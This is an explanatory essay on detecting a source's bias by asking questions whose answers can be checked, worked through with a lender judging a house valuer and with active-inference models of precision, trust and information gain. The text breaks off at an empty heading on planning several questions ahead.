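# Testing a source for bias by asking it questions whose answers can be checked

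## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Testing a source for bias means asking it questions whose answers one can check, and using its errors to judge the answers one cannot check. Suppose a lender relies on a valuer to estimate what houses are worth. Some of the houses sell within months and the land registry records the price, so the lender can compare the valuer's figure with it. Others stay in one family for forty years and never get a sale price. The lender suspects that the valuer inflates the figures, and wants to know by how much, including for the houses that never sell. The valuer is the source, the person or system whose reports someone relies on. The lender is the receiver, who gets the reports and has to decide how far to trust them.

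### Noise and bias

Suppose two valuers, A and B, each value the same five houses before they sell. All figures are in units of $10,000, so 30.0 means $300,000.

| House | Sale price | Valuer A | A's error | Valuer B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.6 | +0.6 | 31.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 31.6 | −0.4 | 32.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 28.8 | +0.3 | 29.8 | +1.3 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 34.3 | −0.7 | 35.3 | +0.3 |
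| 5 | 31.0 | 31.2 | +0.2 | 32.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | 31.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 | +1.0 |

A is wrong about every house, by as much as $7,000, but the errors go both ways and cancel, though real errors would rarely cancel so neatly over five houses. Random error like this, which averages out over many reports, is called noise, and its variance is σ². B's errors scatter just as widely, but around +1.0. That constant part is bias, written b, a systematic error in one direction that does not average out. If σ² is 0.25, noise typically puts a single report off by about 0.5, and the average of twenty-five reports off by about 0.1, or $1,000. B's $10,000 of inflation remains no matter how many reports are averaged.

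Without the sale prices, the figures in B's column look like those of an accurate valuer in a slightly more expensive street. The lender can't distinguish between the two explanations from the reports alone, so it needs some outside fact to check the reports against.

A report is r = x + b + random error, where x is the true price. Before any report arrives, the lender is unsure about both x and b. The lender's prior variance for x is τ² = 9, a spread of about $30,000 around the lender's initial guess, and the prior variance for b is s² = 1, a spread of about $10,000 around zero.

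### Models, beliefs and precision

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference as a single account of perception and action. In this account, an agent perceives by revising its beliefs to fit what it observes, and it acts to bring about observations that it prefers or that reduce its uncertainty.

The theory starts from a generative model, the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden facts produce what it observes. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define it as a joint probability that combines the probability of each hidden state before any evidence comes in with the probability of each outcome given that state. For the lender, the hidden states are the price of the house and the valuer's bias, and the outcomes are the valuer's reports and an occasional recorded sale. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference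 and learning*, distinguish this model from the generative process, which is whatever in the world actually produces the outcomes. The two can differ, and a lender whose model leaves out bias will never infer any, however much the valuer inflates the reports.

An agent updates its beliefs by using its model to infer the probable causes of an outcome. The exact Bayesian calculation is too large for most realistic models, so the agents in this literature approximate it by minimising variational free energy. This is an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the outcome. The valuer example is small enough to calculate exactly.

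A piece of evidence moves a belief further when it has higher precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Suppose the lender expects a house to sell for 30, with variance 9, and the valuer reports 33, with noise variance 0.25. If the lender assumes the valuer is unbiased, the report has precision 1/0.25 = 4, while the lender's own guess has precision 1/9, or about 0.11. The report then gets 4/4.11, or about 97%, of the weight, and the lender's estimate moves to about 32.9. If the valuer's noise variance were also 9, the report and the guess would get equal weight, and the estimate would move only to 31.5. Precision measures scatter, so a valuer who inflates every figure by the same amount can be very precise and still wrong.

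### Choosing what to do next

Beliefs about the present depend on outcomes already in hand, whereas a choice of action has to rest on outcomes that have not happened yet. An active-inference agent therefore scores each policy (a possible sequence of actions) by its expected free energy, and favours the policy with the lowest score. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, a study of how drivers handle uncertain traffic, use a form of it that splits into two values:

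G(π) = − E[ ln P(o) ] − E[ D( Q(h | o, π) ‖ Q(h | π) ) ]

In this formula, π is the policy and G(π) is its expected free energy. The outcomes the agent might observe are written o, and the hidden states h (papers on active inference usually write s, which would clash with the s² above). Q stands for the agent's beliefs, so Q(h | π) is what it expects to believe about the hidden states under the policy before seeing the outcome, and Q(h | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards. P(o) encodes the agent's preferences as if they were predictions, giving high probability to the outcomes it wants. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. E is an average over the outcomes the agent expects under the policy.

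The average of ln P(o) is the policy's pragmatic value, which measures how well its outcomes match what the agent prefers. The average of D is its epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change through what it observes. Both have a minus sign in G, so a low G means high value. Engström and colleagues give the example of a driver who glances in the mirror before overtaking. The glance doesn't itself bring the car nearer its destination, but it shows the driver whether the next lane is clear, which makes it possible to overtake and get there sooner.

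Both values are measured in the same logarithmic units, so an agent can weigh one against the other. Suppose the lender thinks the valuer is equally likely to inflate or not, and that a certain check would settle the question. The epistemic value of the check is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the lender's dislike of paying for the check amounts to 0.3 on the same scale, the lender does better to check. Once the lender is 95% sure one way or the other, the same check is worth only about 0.20, which is less than 0.3, so the lender does better to save the fee. Theorists dispute whether information and preference belong in one sum with equal weight.

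The same study also expresses epistemic value as the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. A question has no epistemic value as a test for inflation if an inflating valuer and an accurate one would give the same answer. The same is true if both would answer at random, even though nobody could predict the reply.

### Epistemic foraging

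The original case for this way of choosing actions was eye movement. The eye sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze, so a person has to build up a scene through quick jumps, or saccades. Friston, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptions as Hypotheses*, treated each saccade as an experiment that gathers data to test beliefs about what is out there. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), then set out the general theory of choice, in which an agent pursues epistemic value until there is no more information to gain and then acts on its preferences. Choosing actions for the uncertainty they are expected to resolve is called epistemic foraging.

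A simulation in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2016) shows the process step by step. The agent faces four corners, two of which hold pictures, and can look at only one corner at a time. A bird beside some seed makes the scene "feed", a bird beside a cat makes it "flee", and a bird diagonally opposite the seed makes it "wait". The scene may also be flipped left to right or top to bottom, so no single corner reveals the answer. The agent prefers a correct verdict and has a strong preference against a wrong one, but it gets no reward simply for looking at a corner. In the trial the paper describes, the agent looks at the lower right and finds nothing useful. It looks at the upper right and finds the bird, then at the upper left and finds the cat. It then looks at the place that registers the verdict "flee". The agent planned only one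 move ahead at each step, but it finished in the fewest moves possible.

The agent made a reasoning error along the way when it ruled out "wait" after the first empty corner. Exact inference would have kept it open. To save computation, Mirza and colleagues had the agent hold separate beliefs about the type of scene and about the flips, so it lost track of how one depended on the other. A lender can make the same mistake by keeping separate beliefs about a house's price and the valuer's bias. After a surprisingly high valuation, those beliefs should depend on each other, because the less of the excess that comes from the house, the more must come from the valuer or from noise.

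Simulated eyes that behave sensibly are evidence that the mathematics works as intended, but they are little evidence about people. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) later fitted this kind of model to the visual searches of human subjects and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The lender's problem depends little on whether brains work this way, because the theory is used here as a method for valuing questions.

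### From looking to asking

Asking a source a question is also an action that samples evidence. *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from looking to asking with a simulated game of Twenty Questions. Two objects sit one above the other, each a square or a triangle and each red or green. Four yes-or-no answers are just enough to tell the sixteen possible arrangements apart, and the agent needed exactly four. It first asked whether there was a square below, and then asked about shape and colour together, so it could infer from a "no" to green that the square was red. Then it did the same for the upper object.

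In that run the simulation supplied true answers. Friston and colleagues then replaced the simulation with a second agent that held confident beliefs, and the questioner adopted them. When both agents began ignorant and could not answer "not sure", they convinced each other of the same description of a scene that did not exist. In another run, an agent that was already sure there was a red square asked about it, and the experimenters falsely answered "no". The agent became less certain and began to lean towards green. Its model had hidden states for the objects and for the topic and form of the conversation, but none for the speaker's honesty, so it could treat a false answer only as evidence about the square.

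Well-chosen questions help a receiver learn efficiently what the source reports, whether or not it is true. Work on communication in this tradition tends to start from trust. *A World unto Itself* (Vasil, Badcock and colleagues, 2019) proposes that humans have a prior belief that their minds are aligned with other people's, and that they communicate largely to gather evidence for it. That may well describe infants pointing things out to their parents. The lender cannot assume such alignment with the valuer, so it needs to use probes. A probe is a question the lender asks the source in order to compare the answer with a check.

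### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if the receiver can establish whether it is true without relying on the source. The receiver can easily rely on the source without noticing. For example, a receiver might check a valuation against the sale price, but if buyers see the valuation before they bid, an inflated figure may raise the price, and the comparison will then hide part of the inflation.

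Few claims are perfectly checkable or perfectly uncheckable, partly because checks differ in cost. Looking up a recorded sale is nearly free, but a second valuation of an unsold house requires a fee, which counts as lost pragmatic value in the expected free energy.

Checks can also come late. If a house sells three years after it was valued, the price shows how the valuer worked then, and the valuer's habits may have changed since. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, simulated a similar problem in vision, in which objects could change while the agent looked elsewhere. The agent looked back soonest at the objects most likely to have changed, because its old observations of them had lost the most value.

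The checks also have errors. For example, a seller in a hurry takes less than a house is worth. If sale prices scatter around true value with a variance of 0.25, the same as the valuer's noise, each comparison has an error variance of 0.5. Its precision drops from 4 to 2, so the lender needs twice as many sales to learn as much about the valuer's bias. Systematic error in the check is worse, since no number of comparisons removes it. A valuer who inflates will look accurate when compared with a second valuer who also inflates.

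Parr and Friston found that their simulated eyes went less often to places where the agent believed its vision was imprecise. They compare this with the joke about the drunkard who looks for his lost key under the streetlamp, and say that he is behaving optimally under their theory. That may be true when he is looking for a single key. But a lender who checks a valuer's answers only where checking is cheap, quick and exact is searching in the same way, and the valuer may know which answers will be checked.

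The lender first needs a model that includes the valuer's bias as well as the price of each house, since otherwise no answer can count as evidence of inflation. It can then work out which probes are worth their cost, and use the comparisons to separate consistent bias from random scatter. The purpose of the test is to apply the resulting estimate to houses that will never sell, but this is only as reliable as the lender's grounds for thinking that the valuer treats those houses in the same way. Finally, the lender has to ask whether the valuer could have told the two kinds of house apart and inflated only the valuations of houses that would not be sold.

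## Representing bias in the receiver's model

Suppose the valuer adds $20,000 to every figure, so that b = 2. The noise variance is still 0.25, and the lender's own guesses are right on average, with variance 9. If m is the lender's guess for a house and r is the valuer's report, the lender's estimate is

estimate = m + w(r − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the variance that the lender attributes to the report, and w is the resulting weight. The lender's estimate includes the inflation b multiplied by w, so over many houses the estimates are too high by w × b on average. A better value for V changes only w, so it can remove the average error only by making w zero, which means ignoring the valuer completely.

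### Learning precision and leaving out bias

The lender can learn V by asking for several fresh valuations of the same house and measuring how much they scatter. Every valuation contains the same inflation, so the inflation doesn't affect the scatter, and the valuer looks very accurate. The measured V is 0.25, the weight is 0.97 as before, and the estimates are about 1.95 too high.

The lender could instead compare valuations with sale prices, but treat every error as noise around zero. The average squared error is then 0.25 + 2², or 4.25, so the weight falls to 9/13.25, or 0.68. The estimates are still about 1.36 too high because the lender has counted the inflation as unreliability.

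| What the lender's model contains | V | Weight | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, learned from scatter | 0.25 | 0.97 | +1.95 | 2.01 |
| Precision, learned from checked errors | 4.25 | 0.68 | +1.36 | 1.70 |
| Precision and a bias of 2 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.49 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared error. A lender that adjusts only the weight does best with a weight of 0.68, but its error is still more than three times that of a lender that subtracts 2 from each report before weighting it.

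Lowering the weight also creates new errors, because it pulls every estimate towards the lender's guess. Suppose the lender guesses $300,000 for each of two houses that are worth $240,000 and $360,000. The valuer reports about $260,000 and $380,000, and the lender, giving the reports a weight of 0.68, estimates about $273,000 and $354,000. The lender overvalues the cheaper house by about $33,000 and undervalues the more expensive one by about $6,000, although the valuer inflated both by the same amount.

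The discount also disappears when the valuer reports repeatedly. If the valuer supplies twenty-five reports on one house, a lender that regards 4.25 as independent noise will give their average a variance of 0.17. The weight returns to 0.98, and the estimate is again about 1.96 too high. A lender whose model has a bias term treats the inflation as common to all twenty-five reports, so it does not expect averaging to remove it.

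### What unchecked reports can reveal

The lender has to know the bias to subtract it. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind available would determine its value, and bias is not identifiable from unchecked reports alone. Suppose the lender has thousands of valuations that average 32, but no sale prices and no idea what the houses are worth on average. The true average may be 32 with a bias of 0, 30 with a bias of 2, or 35 with a bias of −3. The spread of the reports would be the same in each case.

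The same problem arises in forecasting, where an error in the forecasting model can shift quantities that nobody observes. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) shows that biases differing only by such a shift fit the observations equally well. Only the prior can favour one over another, and its contribution does not grow with the length of the record. Treating the bias as an extra hidden variable, as some forecasting methods do, does not solve this problem.

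Suppose the lender's prior has the houses averaging 30 and the bias at zero, with a variance of 1 for each. After an unlimited number of reports averaging 32, the lender knows that the houses' average and the bias must add up to 32. It splits the extra 2 evenly, estimating that the houses average 31 and the bias is 1. Its variance for the bias has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and more reports won't reduce it further.

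A trusted base rate would settle the matter. If the lender knows from land registry records that houses like these average 30, then reports averaging 32 indicate a bias of 2. The lender learns slowly this way, because differences between houses add noise. An unchecked report gives an estimate of b with a variance of 9.25, compared with 0.25 for a report that the lender can check against an exact price, so 37 unchecked reports provide as much information about b as one checked report. Any error in the base rate also carries over into the estimate of the bias. For example, if the valuer's houses are on slightly better streets than the ones on record, the valuer will appear to inflate their values.

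Checks avoid most of these difficulties. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) discusses statistical work that uses machine-made measurements, such as readings of satellite images. It notes that researchers can estimate measurement bias directly once they have some true values, and that a fairly small number may be enough. Correcting for bias this way assumes that the checked cases are representative of the rest, which the lender can't take for granted.

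Sometimes an audit can only put limits on the bias. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing how well models reason about code, considers a score in which some fraction of the results follows the wrong rate. An evaluator who knows the fraction and the rate can correct the score exactly, but one who has only bounds on them, perhaps from auditing a sample, gets a range of possible true scores. Similarly, a lender that knows only that the inflation is between 1 and 3 can place each house only within a range $20,000 wide, before allowing for noise.

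Without sale prices, a second valuer shows the lender only the difference between the two valuers' biases. In the table of five houses at the start, valuer B's figure is exactly 1.0 above valuer A's every time. *Seeking Universal Shot Language Understanding Solutions* (2026) uses the same subtraction on labelled data from several sources. The part that the sources share cancels, which leaves the difference between their biases. But a difference of 1.0 could mean that A is unbiased and B overvalues by 1.0, that A undervalues by 1.0 and B is unbiased, or that A overvalues by 3.0 and B by 4.0.

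To work out biases from differences, the lender must assume something about at least one source. *A robust fusion-extraction procedure with summary statistics* (2021) gives each source its own constant bias and assumes that some of the sources have none, without specifying which. This assumes less than naming an honest valuer in advance. The assumption can still be false, and if most valuers in a town inflate their valuations by the same amount, the honest one will look like the outlier.

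### Forms that a bias term can take

The constant shift used so far is the simplest form, with only one number to learn, so a few checks are enough. It assumes that the valuer inflates a flat and a farmhouse by the same amount, so the lender applies whatever it learns from one in full to the other. If the valuer inflates only farmhouses and the lender has checked only flats, the lender's estimate of the bias on farmhouses will be near zero, with little uncertainty.

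A constant shift makes little sense for a yes-or-no report. Suppose half the houses in a district have a structural defect, and the valuer passes every sound house and half of the defective ones. The valuer is right 75% of the time overall, but a report of a defect is always correct, while a report that a house is sound is correct only two times in three. A receiver with a single figure for reliability would give both reports 75%. The receiver can avoid this by using separate error rates for good news and bad news. *Learning Models from Data with Measurement Error* (2019) studies underreporting, a one-sided error of this kind, and proves that the underlying relationship can be recovered if the error rates are known, for example from validated cases. Where researchers don't know the rates, they can try several assumed values and see how much the conclusion changes. A pair of error rates captures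 the direction of a slant, but it applies to every topic alike unless the receiver keeps a separate pair for each.

The receiver can also suppose that the source belongs to one of several hidden types. In one case in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the receiver faces a sender who is truthful with some probability and otherwise strategic. The strategic sender claims to report as the truthful one does, but chooses reports to push trusting receivers towards a particular conclusion. The receiver interprets each report as coming from a mixture of the two types.

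Suppose the lender thinks it equally likely that the valuer is honest or inflates by 2. A report of 33 on a house that the lender had guessed at 30 raises the probability of inflation only to 61%, because the house might be worth more than the lender guessed. A checked error of +2 raises it above 99.9%. A model with only these two types handles intermediate bias poorly. If the valuer actually inflates by 1, checked errors averaging +1 are equally likely under both types, so the lender stays at 50% after any number of them.

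Types can represent many patterns of behaviour. One type might inflate its valuations of farmhouses but not flats, while another might report honestly whenever a sale is likely. But the lender has to think of each pattern beforehand, because it can't infer a type that its model lacks. If two types give the same answers on every house the lender can check, the lender can't tell them apart by checking.

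None of these forms lets the bias change over time. In a drifting model, the bias takes a small random step between reports. If the steps add a variance of 0.1 a month, a lender that had reduced its variance for the bias to 0.2 will be back at 1.2 after ten months without a check, more uncertain than when it started. Models of advice-taking do something similar. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* represents an adviser's fidelity as a number with no upper or lower limit, and converts it into the probability that a piece of advice is accurate. A fidelity of 0 gives 50%, 1.4 gives about 80% and −1.4 gives about 20%. Negative values allow someone who receives advice that is usually wrong to do the opposite, whereas a weight that stops at zero only lets them ignore it. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*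 (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) had already modelled how volunteers infer an adviser's changing intentions.

*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* distinguishes between an adviser who shifts from mostly honest to mostly misleading and one who keeps to a policy of being honest only 60% of the time. A receiver might confuse the two, but after a run of bad advice should discard old evidence in the first case and keep it in the second. However, fidelity is a single quantity that represents whether the adviser tends to help or mislead, so it cannot show that the adviser is honest about one subject and misleading about another, or leans towards a favourite answer.

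Each of these forms needs an extra step to let bias vary by topic. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) makes trust in expertise depend on topic by specifying which possibilities a source can tell apart. A lender might trust the valuer to distinguish a sound roof from a leaking one, but not dry rot from wet rot. The framework doesn't cover deception, and the paper's conclusion leaves the difference between trusted expertise and trusted honesty to future work. For bias, the lender can give each topic its own b and specify how strongly the biases are correlated, as with the correlation ρ between bias on checkable and uncheckable claims. Checking flats reveals nothing about bias on farmhouses if the two biases are independent, and the model reduces to a constant shift if they are identical.

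Some slants don't appear in any single report. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. A valuer might mention the new kitchen and leave out the planned motorway. To catch this, the lender's model has to include the probability that the valuer mentions a fact at all, given that it is true. If the model had only a b for the size of the errors, the lender would find nothing wrong.

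### What active-inference models of trust contain

Active-inference models of social exchange mostly have no term for a source's bias. They tend to treat trust as precision. *Science and sanity* (2024), for example, remarks that information sources come with weightings of their precision or reliability. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), on cooperation between humans and robots, describes trusting someone as having precise beliefs about how they will respond to one's actions. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), some members of a simulated moving group have information about a target, and the group chooses best when its members assign intermediate precision to one another's movements. These accounts model how much attention a source deserves, but not which way to correct if the source leans one way.

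Models of character are closer to what the lender needs. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014) simulates a game in which an agent decides how much of its wage to invest with a partner, the investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The agent doesn't know whether the partner is prosocial or antisocial. This trait, which the paper calls esteem, makes cooperation more attractive to the partner if positive and less attractive if negative. The simulated partner was antisocial. The agent began undecided, became confident of the partner's character after about ten of the thirty-two rounds, and cooperated less.

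Esteem is a hidden trait with a direction, and the agent learns it from behaviour, so a bias could be represented in the same way. But the partner only makes moves and never reports anything, so it can't misstate the truth. Precision in this model is the agent's confidence that its available plans can achieve what it wants, not a measure of the quality of anyone's information. Moutoussis and colleagues also found that the agent leaned towards cooperating while it still thought the two kinds of partner equally likely, which they compare to giving the benefit of the doubt. In their scheme preferences can affect inference as well as action, so a lender modelled this way could judge its valuer honest partly because it hoped that was true.

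In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) gave an agent four partners and a separate level of confidence in its model of each. A partner may be a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or random, and may be trusting, neutral or hostile towards the agent. After each move by a partner, the agent's confidence in its model of that partner rises if it had given the move a probability above 50%, which is what guessing would give, and falls if the probability was below 50%. In the simulations, confidence was related much more strongly to a partner's predictability than to payoff, with a partial correlation of −0.66 with how surprising the partner was and only 0.09 with payoff.

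A reliable cheat can therefore earn high confidence. In the paper, a hostile exploiter cooperates 10% of the time and a neutral cooperator 80%. Once the agent knows which partner it faces, the exploiter is easier to predict, and its moves add about twice as much confidence on average. This is sensible as long as the confidence is in the agent's whole model of the partner, including its tendency to exploit. If a valuer always adds $20,000, a lender that subtracts it is right to have the same kind of confidence in the valuer, but that confidence is not a reason to take the valuer's figures at face value.

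Shah and Pashea also had one partner turn hostile at round 31. They found that confidence the agent had built up before such a change could keep influencing its choices afterward. Because the agent keeps its confidence outside its generative model, it cannot infer that the confidence is out of date. As in the earlier game, the partners send no reports, so the model has no reporting bias to learn.

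Other models do contain messages. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that searched for an object and told one another where they thought it was. If agents exchange their posterior beliefs (their beliefs after considering the evidence), they count any prior belief they have in common more than once. If two agents each start at 60% for the same location and treat the other's belief as fresh evidence, three exchanges take them to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, although neither has looked anywhere. In one simulation, two agents that were prevented from exploring grew steadily surer of the locations they had favoured from the start. In another, four agents with a strong shared belief visited the favoured location and found nothing, but still could not rule it out because the others' messages outweighed what they saw.

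Çatal and colleagues propose a remedy: send likelihoods, which express what the latest observation implies, and leave out the sender's prior. Both failures disappeared in the repeated simulations. In a wider comparison, agents sharing likelihoods found the object about as often as agents sharing posteriors, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate.

This would correct for one kind of slanted valuer. An honest valuer might expect every house to be worth 34, with variance 1, and inspect a house worth 30. An inspection with noise variance 0.25 gives 30 on average, but combining it with the valuer's expectation gives 30.8. Sending only the inspection result removes the extra $8,000. A valuer who deliberately adds 2 to the result can also add it to a likelihood, and the lender would count the inflated figure as independent evidence. Çatal and colleagues assume full and honest collaboration,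 and leave dishonesty and the discounting of untrusted agents to future research.

In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), agents read one another's posts about two competing ideas. Each agent treats its neighbours' beliefs as hidden states and assumes that posts reflect those beliefs with a fixed reliability. Posts can therefore be misleading, but their reliability is the same for both ideas, so the model cannot represent a neighbour whose posts are biased towards one of them. The agents also expect posts to be more informative when the neighbour holds the correct belief. Since they judge correctness by their own opinions, they prefer to read neighbours who agree with them.

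Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023), in *Small steps for mankind*, went further in assuming trust and modelled communication as a convergence of beliefs between the people talking. They put one dissenter who resisted the consensus among forty-nine agents who broadly shared it, and the dissenter's idea spread. A determined liar also influences others while resisting their influence, but the listeners in this model have no variable to represent that trait.

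A simulation of language learning comes closest to a learned bias. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) describes three agents that watched for visitors from different positions and called out what they believed. All three used the same mapping from beliefs to calls. A child that began without any mapping then saw and heard the same things as its parent, and counted how often each call went with each state of the world. After thirty-two episodes it had learned the language almost completely.

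The child's counts form a full table of what the speaker says in each situation. If the parent had called "friend" for some of the foes, the table could have recorded this separately for each kind of situation, so the method is more flexible than representing bias as a constant shift. But the child can fill in the table only for situations it can see for itself, and the speakers in the simulation are honest. The agents also favour mappings that give each call one clear meaning, which would probably make it harder to record an occasional lie.

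One has to look outside active inference for a model that includes sender bias. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), a receiver first judges how likely a message is to be honest, then updates its guesses about what the sender believes and what the sender wants the receiver to believe. If a message seems 80% likely to be honest, the first guess moves four-fifths of the way towards it and the second moves one-fifth. The receiver can therefore learn something about the sender's aims from a lie, which a precision-only receiver would only discount.

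In active inference, a modeller can add the sender's bias as a hidden state. The difficulty comes from the shortcut used by the agent in the bird-and-cat scenes, which for the lender means keeping separate beliefs about price and bias. After one unchecked report, exact calculation reduces the lender's variance for the bias from 1 to 0.90. With separate beliefs, the variance drops to 0.20, because the lender updates each belief as though it knew the other quantity exactly. Looking up the sale price would have given the same variance, so the lender would see little reason to pay for a check.

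## Choosing which questions to ask

If the lender's model lets the price and the bias depend on each other, the lender can calculate, before asking a question, how much the answer would teach it about the valuer. This amount is the question's epistemic value, which Gershman calls information gain in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019). When all the uncertainties are normally distributed, as in the valuer example, the epistemic value reduces to a short formula.

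### How much one report reveals about bias

Suppose the lender asks for a valuation and checks the price as well as it can, which leaves it with a best estimate whose error has variance v. The valuation can differ from that estimate because of the valuer's bias, the valuer's noise, or the error in the estimate. The lender wants to measure only the bias, but the noise and the estimate's error together add a variance of σ² + v to that measurement.

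The lender's precision for b starts at 1/s², and the report adds 1/(σ² + v). With normal distributions, the information gained is half the natural logarithm of the old variance divided by the new one:

information about b = ½ ln( 1 + s² / (σ² + v) )

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. With s² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the results are:

| Check on the price | v | Variance of b afterwards | Information about b |
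|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.20 | 0.805 nats |
| Rough | 1 | 0.56 | 0.294 nats |
| None | 9 | 0.90 | 0.051 nats |

A second valuation that is typically off by about $10,600 would count as the rough check here. Combining it with the lender's initial guess leaves v at 1.

An unchecked report is a poor test of the valuer because v is so large. The first exactly checked report gives about sixteen times as much information about the valuer as the first unchecked one, so a lender that wants to learn about the valuer should ask about houses with recorded sale prices.

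Checking a report exactly adds 4 to the lender's precision for b, while checking one roughly adds only 0.8, because the rough check's error is large compared with the valuer's noise. Rough checks are therefore the better buy only if they cost less than a fifth as much as exact ones.

The formula assumes the same bias on every house, so it does not apply to a valuer who is honest only when the valuation can be checked.

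### When to stop checking

Each check makes the next one less informative. After n exact checks, the lender's variance for the bias is 1/(1 + 4n). Substituting this for s² gives the value of one more check.

| Exact check | Variance of b beforehand | Information about b |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| 2nd | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3rd | 0.111 | 0.184 |
| 5th | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| 6th | 0.048 | 0.087 |
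| 10th | 0.027 | 0.051 |

The tenth exact check provides exactly as much information about the bias as the first unchecked report did at the start. After nine exact checks, though, an unchecked report would provide only about 0.0015 nats, so this equality is no reason to switch to unchecked reports. The lender already knows the bias to within about $1,600, so it can't learn much more from any question.

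If a check costs c on the same logarithmic scale, the lender should continue while the next check is worth more than c. It makes five checks at a cost of 0.1, one at 0.3 and none at 0.9. Equivalently, the lender should stop once the variance for b falls below (σ² + v)(e^(2c) − 1), which is about 0.055 for exact checks at a cost of 0.1.

In this model the variance depends on the number of checks and not on the answers, so the lender can decide in advance how many to make. In the model with two types of valuer, one honest and one who inflates by 2, the variance also depends on the answers. A checked error of +2 leaves little doubt that the valuer inflates, so the lender can stop. After an error of +1, the lender is no surer than before and has good reason to check again.

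Putting a money value on a nat is harder. Gershman points out that ordinary decision theory already gives agents a reason to seek information when they face a sequence of decisions, because what they learn now improves later choices. The lender can therefore skip the logarithmic scale and calculate how much money a check would save.

Suppose an error of $10,000 on a loan costs the lender $200 on average, the cost grows with the square of the error, and an exact check costs $450. If the lender will value only one unsold house, the first check saves about $134, so it isn't worth buying. If it will value a hundred, the first check saves about $13,400, the third about $630 and the fourth about $340, so it should buy three. For a thousand houses, it should buy ten. These figures ignore the little that the lender learns about bias from unchecked reports. A stopping rule based on information alone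 gives the same number of checks in all three cases, unless the lender adjusts c to reflect how often it will use the result.

### Learning about the valuer or about the house

The drawback of a question whose answer the lender can check exactly is that the lender already knows the answer. It can learn about the valuer from a valuation of a house that sold for $300,000, but it learns nothing new about the price. A valuation of an unsold house gives it a lot of information about the house but very little about the valuer.

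| House in question | Information about the bias | Further information about the price |
|---|---|---|
| Exact price known | 0.805 | 0 |
| Roughly checked | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Unchecked | 0.051 | 1.052 |

From an unchecked report, the lender learns 1.857 nats about the price and the bias taken together, which is 0.754 more than the sum of the two columns. The extra 0.754 nats are about how the price and the bias are related. For example, the lender learns from a high report that if the house isn't expensive, the valuer probably inflates valuations.

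An active-inference agent that counts information about everything in its model would score a question about the unchecked house at 1.857 nats and one about the house with a known price at only 0.805. If both questions cost the same and the agent plans only one step ahead, it will ask about the unchecked house. It will favor the house with a known price only if its designer gives more weight to information about the bias, or if it plans far enough ahead to account for how knowing the bias will help later.

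Some versions of expected free energy count the two kinds of information separately. In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) use one term for hidden states and another, called novelty, for the model's lasting parameters, and note that researchers can also weight each term separately. A price is a state because it belongs to one house, while the valuer's bias is a parameter because it carries over from house to house.

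The usual formula for the novelty term calculates how much the agent would learn about the parameter from the outcome and the hidden state together. For an unsold house, these are the report and the true price, and the formula gives 0.805 nats. A lender that never learns the price gains only 0.051 nats. The total of 1.857 is still correct, but an agent that chose probes by the novelty term alone would not distinguish houses it can check from houses it can't, so it has to calculate the gain from only what it will observe.

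The other part of expected free energy is also disputed. Gershman considers a version in which the probabilities that represent preferences are the agent's own predictions under each policy. Minimising expected free energy then means maximising information gain minus the unpredictability of the outcome. He concludes that this is equivalent to maximising information gain only if the agent's inference is exact and its actions completely determine the outcomes. Otherwise the agent also shows a form of risk aversion, because it prefers predictable outcomes. Read strictly, the second condition leaves the agent nothing to learn, because an answer that is certain in advance carries no information.

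The lender would then be unable to use the scores to choose between some questions. Suppose it can ask about either of two unsold houses, a less familiar one with a price variance of 9 and a more familiar one with a price variance of 1. The report on the less familiar house would provide 1.857 nats in total, and the other report would provide 1.099. But the report on the less familiar house is also less predictable by the same 0.758 nats, so the two questions get equal scores.

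The difficulty disappears if the preferences are fixed separately. A lender that dislikes only paying fees, and doesn't mind whether a valuation is high or low, ranks questions by information minus cost. But if it strongly prefers to find that its valuer is accurate, a question can score badly because it might reveal inflated valuations. Preferences in such a model should therefore cover the cost of the check and the quality of later loans, but not whether the valuer passes.

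### Planning several questions ahead

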